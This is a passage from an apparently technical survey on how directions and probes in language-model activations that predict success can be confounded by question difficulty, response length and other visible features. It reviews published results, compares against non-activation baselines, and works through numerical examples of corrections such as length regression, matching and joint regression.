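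The object never appeared in the new probe's training data, yet the probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

Some of this overlap follows from the procedure. Choosing images that score highly along one direction would make the new direction more similar to it even if the original direction were perfect and its errors came from random noise. The false positives alone therefore don't show that the ordinary probe relies on the wrong features.

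Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring accuracy on images whose backgrounds they had replaced at random, which they call *hard accuracy*. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and the mean difference's fell from 80% to 54%, where chance is 50%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for some of the loss. But the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%.

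They propose two other measures. A *segmentation score* gives the share of the evidence for an object that comes from inside its outline, which was 16% for the ordinary probe and 14% for the mean difference. *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the score moves when an edit leaves the object in place, such as flipping the image or changing its background. If the edit shifts the activation by Δz, and v has length one, the robustness is the average of

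1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The mean difference scored 0.908 for changed backgrounds, the lowest of the five methods compared in their standard form. A random direction in so many dimensions would score close to 1, so 0.908 is worse than it appears.

Adding training images improved the accuracy of the ordinary probe but not of the mean difference. This fits the algebra in the previous section, because a larger sample estimates the same gaps more precisely but does not shrink them.

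The false-positive procedure can also be applied to outcome labels. In the worked example, the mean difference misclassifies all 100 failures on easy questions as successes. Subtracting the average of the other 800 failures from the average of these 100 gives a direction computed without any successes. Its AUROC is still 0.83, although it points slightly away from checking, because the model checked its work in only a quarter of the easy failures and nearly half of the hard ones.

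### Baselines without activations

Beating a random control shows only that a direction predicts something. A harder test is to predict success from information outside the activations, such as the wording of the question, and see whether activations do any better. Kazei found that they did little better at predicting correctness. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 points higher than that of the strongest baseline built from the prompt, but 2.5 points lower on questions about obscure facts. Both differences are smaller than the three to six points by which results varied between splits of the data.

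The probe did much better at separating refusals from wrong answers, beating a word-frequency baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode whether it will refuse, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline and measured what activations add to it. In one task, a model reads the description of a hacking technique or software weakness and has to recall its catalogue number. The answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

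The baseline combines five sources: the answer's identity (the catalogue number or chosen letter), its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. A separate classifier turns each source into a score, and another classifier combines the five scores. The researchers then add a sixth score from the activations and measure the increase in AUROC.

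| Task | Model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

A classifier given only the catalogue number reaches an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen, so an AUROC of 0.94 from activations is not by itself strong evidence of an internal error signal. Whether a catalogue number exists depends only on the number, and the same numbers can appear in both training and test data, so a classifier can learn which ones are fake.

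The gains on catalogue numbers are tiny partly because the baseline is already close to a perfect 1. They close about 14% of the remaining gap for both models, compared with 16% and 24% on multiple choice. Llama's multiple-choice responses usually include an explanation, and including the full response in the baseline cuts Llama's gain on that task to 0.0387, or 17% of the gap. By this rough measure, the activations add about as much on catalogue numbers as on multiple choice.

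The gain also depends heavily on what the baseline includes. Without the signals from generation, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline drops to 0.568 and the gain from activations rises to 0.257, although the combined predictor gets worse. A paper that compared activations only with text and length would report the larger gain.

A baseline can also be weak for technical reasons. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes fitting a probe on a handful of surface features together with 24,576 numbers from the activations. In one set of questions, the surface features received 0.011% of the weight, so the probe behaved as if they weren't there. The paper then avoids this by compressing the activations before adding the surface features.

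*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends using a fitted baseline, rather than random directions, as the default comparison. Its probe, which predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.11. It beat a predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). A probe trained to predict correctness predicted shortcut sensitivity just as well, which the paper attributes to overlap between sensitivity and difficulty.

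Even a comparison with a fair baseline doesn't show what a direction represents. A model computes its token probabilities from its final activations, so a direction could represent the model's evidence that its answer is right and still add nothing to a baseline that includes those probabilities. A gain over the baseline doesn't show that a direction represents correctness either, because the gains on multiple choice could come from anything the five sources measure badly, including how hard each question is for the model.

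## Question difficulty

In the worked example, a direction meant to represent checking was only 8 degrees from the direction for easiness. The same thing can happen in a real model only if the model fails more often on hard questions, which is true almost by definition, and its activations differ between easy and hard questions. Several teams have tested the second condition by training probes on difficulty ratings instead of outcomes.

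### Probes trained on difficulty ratings

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 open models for question difficulty. Their questions came from Easy2Hard-Bench, which gives each question a numerical difficulty rating. The ratings reflect how well human contestants did on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the programming site Codeforces, and how well language models did on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The probes used activations from the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. Lugoloobi and Russell scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

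The best probes reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, and the lowest AMC figure for any model was 0.82. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But AMC and GSM8K differ in their problems as well as in the source of their ratings, so either difference could explain the gap in scores.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared human difficulty ratings of AMC problems with models' success rates on the same problems, meaning the share of a model's sampled answers that were right. Probes for the human ratings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Probes for the success rates reached 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models, and for GPT-OSS-20B the correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. A baseline that used only the words of the problem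 scored 0.72 to 0.74 for the human ratings and 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rates. Much of what makes a problem hard for people is therefore visible in its wording.

The success rates are also noisy. For GPT-OSS-20B, each is estimated from five answers, and a problem that the model solves nine times in ten will score five out of five 59% of the time. As the model solves more problems, more of them score five out of five, so their success rates can't rank them by difficulty. This may explain some of the drop from 0.58 to 0.40. Still, at every level of effort, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so it detects something about what is hard for this particular model.

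*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) traces a difficulty direction to individual attention heads. The method zeroes the output of all heads but one, measures how far the remaining signal lies along the direction, and compares the results for hard and easy problems. The models' accuracy also fell as the rated difficulty of the mathematics problems rose. In that data, difficulty is therefore both represented in the activations and correlated with failure, which are the two conditions for a confound.

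Probes can learn to predict difficulty without ratings or graded answers. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, defined a problem's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B writes when it tries to solve it. They trained probes on the activations of four models processing 497 olympiad-style problems, and the probes' predictions correlated with the measured difficulty at 0.77 to 0.79. Predictions from the four models' activations also correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. Simple features of the problem text explained about half the variation in these predictions.

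Ishraq and colleagues describe difficulty as spread over many directions. They repeated the fit using a limited number of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The correlation was 0.45 with one component per layer, 0.63 with five, and 0.75 with 20, which was close to the full result. A single difficulty direction could also produce this pattern, because a direction at an angle to all the principal components would take many of them to describe. In either case, the mean difference would reflect difficulty.

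### Steering along a difficulty direction

Lugoloobi and Russell also used their AMC probe to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They added multiples of the probe's weight vector to the model's activations, from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"). Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, shortened the outputs and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although steering at +1 raised it on the hard ones.

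In the example Lugoloobi and Russell print, the unsteered model repeats one word until it reaches the length limit. With a push of −3, it writes a short solution with some code and gets the right answer. The gain may therefore come from breaking repetition or prompting the model to use code, and the vector could do either without representing difficulty. A push of the same size towards "hard" did not help, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. But they report no test with random directions, so it isn't clear how many other vectors would have worked as well. They steered only one model and acknowledge that the effect may be specific to it.

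Ishraq and colleagues compared the difficulty direction with a random one, and fixed their analysis before running the experiment. For 60 problems, they pushed Qwen3.5-4B's layer 15 activations by two standard deviations along the difficulty direction at every token of the prompt. The probes at later layers then predicted that the reasoning would be about 20% longer after a push towards "hard" and about 17% shorter after a push towards "easy". A random push of the same size hardly changed the predictions.

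The actual length of the reasoning did not change. If it had changed as much as the probes predicted, reasoning under the two pushes would have differed in length by roughly 30% to 45%. The measured difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about −9% to +12%. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96% throughout. A probe's direction can therefore predict how long the model will reason without controlling that length, at least at this layer and with a push of this size. A larger push, or one along several directions at once, might still have an effect.

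### Predicting success from the question alone

These studies show that activations encode question difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction, which comes from the last token of the question, almost certainly reflects that difficulty.

The prompt completely determines the activation at that token, so the activation can reflect only the question and what the model has already computed about its response, such as a retrieved birth year or a coming refusal. The models used deterministic decoding, always taking the most probable next token, so the prompt also determines the answer, and each question has one fixed label.

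Sampling the answers instead would make the labels partly random, but the activation would contain no more information and could at best represent the model's success rate on each question. Representing that rate is enough for a high AUROC. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A score that only separates the two halves has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it is the same for every attempt at a given question.

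Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question always has a within-question AUROC of 0.5. Most studies collect one attempt per question, which makes λ zero, so their AUROC measures only how well a score ranks different questions. To see how far difficulty alone can go, Bulut scored each of 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1 models by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score ignores the attempt itself, and its AUROC was 0.873, inside the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes.

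Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their direction with a classifier that had no access to the model. The classifier received a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI embedding model. They trained both on TriviaQA with the same labels and tested them on six sets of questions. The ranges below cover six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUROC of the direction | AUROC of the question-text classifier |
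|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better for five of the six models, so the direction's performance there doesn't require information that only the model has. On the other factual sets, the direction did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence that it reflects the model's own competence. They also say that the direction fails on arithmetic, but in the table it works on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" and fails on word problems that take several steps.

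A direction that represents how familiar a question's subject is would also transfer between sets of factual questions. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, who is also famous; the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions about famous people are easy for nearly every model, so these scores could reflect either familiarity or a judgement of whether this particular model will be right.

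"I don't know" answers scored low along the direction, partly because the researchers counted them as failures when they computed it. But these answers also scored lower than other wrong answers, which had the same label, so the direction also tracks how the model is about to respond, or the lack of familiarity that leads it to respond that way.

### Baselines that describe the question

One way to control for difficulty is to compare the probe with a classifier that is given features of the question, including its expected difficulty. Kazei used a baseline of this kind, and the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat it by only 2.4 percentage points. The baseline's features included each question's category: well-known older facts, obscure older facts, or recent events. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62%, 33% and 19% of the questions in these categories, respectively, so Kazei calls the category a "difficulty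 oracle".

Always guessing "wrong" gives an accuracy of 70.0%. The baseline reached 77.9% using the wording and subject area, and 80.0% when also given the category. The probe reached 82.4%. Comparing the probe only with guessing would show a gain of 12.4 points, but the description of the question accounts for 10 of them. On older facts alone, the probe outperformed the baseline by 3.0 points.

The activations may contain more than the category even if they predict only slightly better than the category baseline. Obscure facts are hard because the model has often failed to learn them, and its activations may directly reflect that failure. The baseline's score already includes any part of that signal that the category also predicts.

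The result also depends heavily on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, activations added 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, relative to the best baseline built from the prompt. On TriviaQA, they added 21.3 and 9.6. Kazei drew equal numbers of successes and failures for these tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but both models were tested on the same sets of questions. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

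Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, and refusals counted as failures. Excluding them still left gains of 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may be responsible, since one stage taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. Such training encourages an internal representation of whether the model can answer correctly. The published descriptions of Qwen3's training include no similar stage.

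There is less evidence of a gain from activations in mathematics. Bulut predicted whether two small models would solve problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, using each problem's rated level, topic and simple text counts, along with the model's identity. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, some of them computed from activations, raised the AUROC to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.054 to 0.167. The test had only 17 problems, so a moderate gain remains possible. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a gain of about 0.05 across questions over its own question features.

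Bulut's results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Gemma-4 E4B, the problem description separated successes from failures perfectly, so activations could not improve on it. For Ministral-3 3B, the description scored only 0.69 to 0.73. Ministral solved many more problems when allowed to write longer responses, and its results varied more between attempts.

### Comparing models that disagree

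Even a detailed description of a question can miss things that make it hard. *Masked by Consensus* instead uses a second language model's activations as the baseline. If the first model's activations predict its success only because they represent the question, the second model's activations for the same question should predict the first model's success just as well.

*Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model's own activations predict its success better than other models' activations do. It trains probes of both kinds for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using activations at the end of the question, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. Gemma's activations predicted its own success slightly better than other models' activations did on factual questions, but they were also the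 best at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. With that much agreement, a signal of whether Gemma knows the answer also predicts whether Llama does, so any advantage of Llama's own signal is hard to detect. The paper therefore trains the probes on all the questions but tests them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. If the two models are equally able, a question's general difficulty doesn't help predict which of them will get it right.

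On these questions, a model's own activations did better than other models' activations in all nine factual comparisons. When a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was added as another comparison, the original three models' advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and up to 0.081 at the best layer. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and became reliable from roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits a model retrieving facts as it processes the question. There was no consistent advantage in mathematics. Other models' activations often did better on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, although each pair of models had only about 140 to 220 questions available.

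The advantage is small, and even with it, the three models' own probes had AUROCs of only roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the factual disagreements, compared with about 0.75 to 0.8 on the full sets. These figures are estimates derived from the published differences and percentages. Most of the probes' apparent ability to predict success disappears on questions where the models disagree. However, these questions are often borderline and would be harder to predict in any case.

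The design may also exaggerate the advantage of a model's own probe. Suppose a probe learns from Gemma's activations that Llama tends to succeed when Gemma has retrieved an answer. That rule works on most of the training questions, but it predicts the wrong outcome on questions where only one of the two models succeeds. A probe trained on Llama's own activations doesn't have this problem. A gap between the two probes still requires some information about a particular model's success, but that may partly be information in Gemma's activations about Gemma's success, rather than in Llama's activations about Llama's.

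The paper also measures how much of the signal comes from the subject matter. It replaces each question with a sentence listing only the question's names and nouns, then trains new probes on the model's activations for that sentence. The new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates the topic and level. On GSM1K they performed at chance, because nouns such as "savings account" don't indicate how many steps a problem takes.

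### When difficulty is a confound

Whether this counts against an outcome-labelled direction depends on whose difficulty the direction represents and what it is used for. Difficulty for people is correlated with a model's success but is a separate property. Under deterministic decoding, though, a question is easy for the model exactly when the model gets it right, so a researcher who held that kind of difficulty fixed would have no successes and failures left to compare. If the direction is meant to represent "this model will succeed on this question", then it is meant to represent difficulty for the model.

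A direction that predicts success can be useful even if it represents only question difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for five model configurations and sent each MATH problem to the one with the best balance of predicted success and cost. Their system matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest configuration at about 70% lower cost. This method can work whether the probes detect a missing skill or a problem statement that looks hard, as long as new problems resemble those used in training.

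Ishraq and colleagues used their difficulty probe to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem. On competition problems, predicting that answers to easier problems would be more robust gave an AUROC of 0.88 over 34 labelled cases. On MATH, the same rule scored 0.35 because answers to easier problems were less robust. Most of the MATH labels depended on one type of rewriting, which was applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The way a dataset is built can therefore determine whether easier problems appear more or less robust, and a direction learned from its labels would reflect that relationship.

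If the direction is supposed to represent sound reasoning or the correctness of a particular answer, difficulty for this model is also a confound. A direction that represents how often the model fails a question gives a lucky right answer the same low score as the wrong answers to that question. Controlling for human ratings or other models' results removes only the part of difficulty that this model shares with them. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question removes all of it, but this works only after the model has begun to write, and only on questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

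## Length and other visible features of the output

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for length. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B version, and kept only the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right responses to the same problem for the smaller model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the larger. For comparison, the larger model's responses averaged 5,034 tokens on one of the benchmarks they drew on and 11,382 on another. Responses that run into the output limit usually count as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

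When attempts at different questions are pooled, length alone can predict success about as well as a probe does. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used response length to predict eight open models' success on MATH-500 problems and got AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929. Bulut gives a range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes. Length generally did worse on other benchmarks, although it reached 0.965 on one. The strongest case in the study came from a model without reasoning training, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning models. Switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on or off didn't change how well length predicted success on open-ended mathematics. Althoubi concludes that the effect depends on whether the answer format is open-ended or multiple-choice, rather than on reasoning training.

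The link between length and failure varies across benchmarks and models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found that the median wrong reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. Long responses were a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% of the responses in its longest group right, only a few points below its best group. The paper's explanation is that this model writes at length anyway, so an unusually long response isn't a sign of difficulty.

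*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the length gap between right and wrong responses widens as problems get harder. A direction averaged over same-question pairs may therefore reflect length more strongly just because the researcher chose harder questions.

### Length inside the model

A gap in length affects the mean difference only if activations also vary with length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, found evidence that they do. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary, here one of 2,048 directions. The training data were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's activations at the breaks between reasoning steps on 500 MATH problems, with no labels for length or anything else.

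They then compared steps from responses under 1,000 tokens with steps from responses over 8,000 tokens, and identified the dictionary directions most active in each group. On a two-dimensional map, the two sets of directions formed separate clusters, weakly in the early layers and much more clearly in the middle and late ones.

The clusters may not represent length itself. They could represent difficulty, since problems that take under 1,000 tokens are probably much easier than problems that take over 8,000, and Zhang and colleagues did not control for difficulty. The directions could also represent position, because most steps in a long response come thousands of tokens into the text, where a short response has no steps. If wrong responses are longer, a direction learned from outcome labels could partly represent length, difficulty or position, and correcting for token count may remove only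 some of these confounds.

Activations can also reflect the length of a response before the model writes it. Ishraq and colleagues defined difficulty by how much a model writes, so their difficulty probes are also probes for the length of the upcoming response.

### Pooled runs and runs on the same task

Whether successes or failures are longer can depend on which ones a researcher compares. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a clear example in coding agents, which are language models inside a software framework that lets them read files, edit code and run tests. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. Each agent made one attempt at almost every bug.

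When Mehtiyev and Assunção pooled each agent's tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. The result reversed when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 63% of these tasks.

Task difficulty can explain the first result. Every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. An agent also fails more often on these tasks, so its failures come mainly from tasks on which it would have taken many steps anyway.

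Comparing runs on the same task removes this effect but introduces another. Because each agent tried each task only once, a success and a failure on the same task always come from different agents. The agents that solved more tasks tended to wait longer before their first edit and spend more of their steps testing. If these habits also make their runs longer, successful runs will be longer on average even if the extra steps don't help.

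A made-up example shows that these two effects are enough to produce the reversal. Suppose two agents each try the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and the number of steps depends only on the agent and the task's difficulty, not on whether the agent succeeds.

| Agent | Tasks | Steps per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Easy | 35 | 90 |
| Thorough | Hard | 55 | 50 |
| Hasty | Easy | 25 | 70 |
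| Hasty | Hard | 45 | 10 |

The thorough agent's failures average 51.7 steps and its successes 42.1. The hasty agent's failures average 40.0 steps and its successes 27.5. Failures are longer for both agents because most of them are on hard tasks.

If the agents' outcomes are independent at each level of difficulty, about 84 tasks will be solved by only one agent, and on about 72 of them that will be the thorough agent. The successful run is ten steps longer on those 72 tasks and ten steps shorter on the other 12. Both of the study's patterns appear, even though length is unrelated to success for a given agent at a given level of difficulty.

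Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that agent identity confounds their same-task comparison, so the reversal doesn't show that an agent would do better by taking more steps. Repeated runs by one agent on one task would avoid confounding by either the agent or the task. Yi and colleagues had such data for mathematics, and the failures were longer.

Mehtiyev and Assunção recorded no activations. If activations vary with length, though, a direction computed from one agent's pooled runs would point partly towards short runs, while a direction computed from same-task pairs, with one model running in several frameworks, could point partly towards long runs.

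### Regressing length out

The simplest correction is to estimate how each number in the activation changes with length and subtract the estimate. For each dimension j, the researcher fits a straight line,

hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼL + rⱼ

where L is the length, and keeps only the residual rⱼ. If b is the vector of slopes and Δ_L is the average length of the successes minus that of the failures, the mean difference of the residuals is

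v_r = v − Δ_L b

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applied this correction for prompt length. He recorded Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's activations at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks and trained a probe to predict whether the model's code would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881. Regressing prompt length out of all 2,560 activation dimensions lowered it to 0.842, while prompt length alone scored 0.657. Three more flexible models of prompt length did no better.

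The comparison with prompt length alone is the most convincing part. Even if the residuals still encoded prompt length nonlinearly, a probe that used only this information should score no more than about 0.66, so prompt length can't explain an AUROC of 0.842.

However, Di Cicco did not correct for code length or task difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model solved 40.1% of them on the first attempt. A limit of 1,024 output tokens also made tasks that need long programs harder to pass. The remaining signal could therefore mostly reflect task difficulty.

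Activations can also depend on length in a way that a straight line doesn't fit. Suppose that four responses are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, and that each doubling moves the activation by one unit along some axis, giving values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the best straight-line fit to length leaves residuals of −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, so the activations still contain information about length.

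The correction can even add a length component to a direction that had none. Suppose the model fails either by giving up early or by repeating itself, so that the shortest and longest responses are failures and the other two are successes. Before the correction, both groups average 1.5 on this axis, so length contributes nothing to the mean difference. Afterwards, the successes average 0.3 and the failures −0.3, a difference of 0.6.

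The logarithm of length would work perfectly here, but researchers rarely know the right curve in advance, and it may differ across dimensions. Althoubi cites Vashurin and colleagues, who proposed subtracting a fitted length trend from uncertainty scores and similarly warned that a linear fit may not be enough for multi-step reasoning.

### Matching on length

Matching controls for length without choosing a curve, as regression requires. The researcher sorts attempts into bins of similar length and compares successes with failures inside each bin. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) uses both regression and matching, and the two didn't always give the same result.

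One study tracked the path that a model's activation takes as the model writes. It measured *directness*, the straight-line distance from the first activation to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. A wandering path becomes less direct as it continues, so longer responses score lower simply because they are longer. On programming problems from Codeforces, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 across six reasoning models. After the researchers corrected for length by regressing directness on its logarithm, the median correlation was +0.41, so harder problems then seemed to produce more direct paths.

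Three other corrections served as robustness checks. Regressing on one over the square root of length ranked the models almost identically to the main correction, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For length-binned matching, the rank correlation with the main correction was −0.62, so models with a high corrected value under one method tended to have a low value under the other. The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones remained under all four corrections, though its size varied.

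A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, gave more consistent rankings. But its median correlation with difficulty ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods, and some dependence on length remained after the main correction. The choice of correction could matter just as much for a direction learned from outcome labels, although Gjølbye and colleagues corrected statistics about paths.

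Matching on length requires successes and failures of similar length, which may be scarce when the two typically differ by thousands of tokens. It can also reintroduce difficulty as a confound in the opposite direction, with successes now coming from harder questions. Suppose that on easy questions a model's right answers take 1,000 tokens and its wrong ones 5,000, while on hard questions its right answers take 5,000 tokens and its wrong ones 10,000. Only the 5,000-token bin contains both outcomes, and there every success is on a hard question and every failure on an easy one. The matched direction would point partly from easy questions towards hard ones. Matching within each question would prevent this, but in this example it would leave no pairs to compare.

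### Correcting for several properties at once

Responses of equal length can still look very different. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same task. One read the code first and eventually solved the task, while the other started editing immediately and never recovered from the errors that followed.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the text of reasoning traces that led to right and wrong answers, holding length, model and question fixed. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, traces with wrong answers had 0.435 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters and a slightly more varied vocabulary. On a second set of tasks, they had more repeated phrases and a less varied vocabulary, but the difference in hedging was too uncertain to interpret. A direction corrected only for length could therefore still represent hesitation or repetition,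 and which one could depend on the task.

If a researcher can label such features, joint regression can control for them all at once. The regression starts from the same sum of contributions as the algebra, but uses measured amounts of each property and solves for the vectors. The success vector is the difference in activations associated with success when the other labelled properties stay the same. In the worked example, adding easiness as a second label gives a success vector with a component of 0.2 along checking and none along easiness.

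If length is the only other label and the regression has no penalty, joint regression gives the same direction as v_r and changes only its size. The advantage of joint regression is that it can include many properties.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested the method on image and caption embeddings rather than a language model's activations. They labelled every image for 256 visual concepts and estimated all the concept directions together with ridge regression, which adds a penalty to keep the estimates stable. The typical overlap between two directions, measured as a root-mean-square cosine, was 0.171 for differences between group means and 0.111 for joint regression. It fell to 0.057 when they also trained small networks to separate the concepts. Training these networks changes the embeddings, so it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know what an existing model represents.

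The group means were still better at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.868 for the full method. This is expected because correlated concepts provide extra evidence when a direction includes them. A lower AUROC after a correction therefore doesn't mean the correction failed. The main limitation is that the regression controls only for labelled properties. A researcher who labels length and hedging but not repetition may still get a direction that represents repetition.

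Xenos and colleagues tried to avoid that limitation with a method that needs no labels for the confound. For each class of examples, they computed a *scatter matrix* S, which records how far the activations lie from a shared centre in every direction. They then found the directions in which the target class scatters more than the other classes do, using the leading eigenvectors of

A = S(target) − r · average S(other classes)

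where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other classes. Finally, they projected the steering vector onto these directions and discarded the rest.

In their experiment with a planted topic, this reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543. That score was nearly as high as when they subtracted the known topic direction, although the method used no topic labels. The experiment doesn't show that the method would remove length, because the planted confound was a topic.

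Applying it to successes and failures also raises a mathematical problem. With only two classes, the shared centre is the midpoint between their averages, so both averages lie equally far from it, in opposite directions. Each scatter matrix is then the covariance within the class plus the same term, vvᵀ/4. If r is 1, this term cancels:

A = Σ₊ − Σ₋

Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within the successes and the failures. The projection now favours directions in which successes vary more than failures, regardless of how far apart the two groups are. It would tend to suppress length if length varies more among failures than among successes, but it could also suppress the target if the target varies more among failures. The method is better suited to data with several classes. In Xenos and colleagues' tests, adding five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

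### When length is part of how success happens

All these corrections assume that the researcher wants length removed. If length is a mediator, removing it also removes some of the target. In the earlier example of careful and careless attempts, carefulness helped only by making the model more likely to write out its working. If responses with working are long and the others are short, correcting for length could remove most or all of the target.

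The share of careful attempts is then 33 percentage points higher among successes than among failures, and the share of long responses is 55 points higher. Carefulness is 60 points more common among long responses than among short ones. Regressing out length therefore subtracts 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 from the carefulness gap, reducing it to zero. It also removes the length gap, so the corrected direction is zero if the activations represent only these two properties. A researcher might conclude that the original direction represented only length, even though carefulness caused the extra successes.

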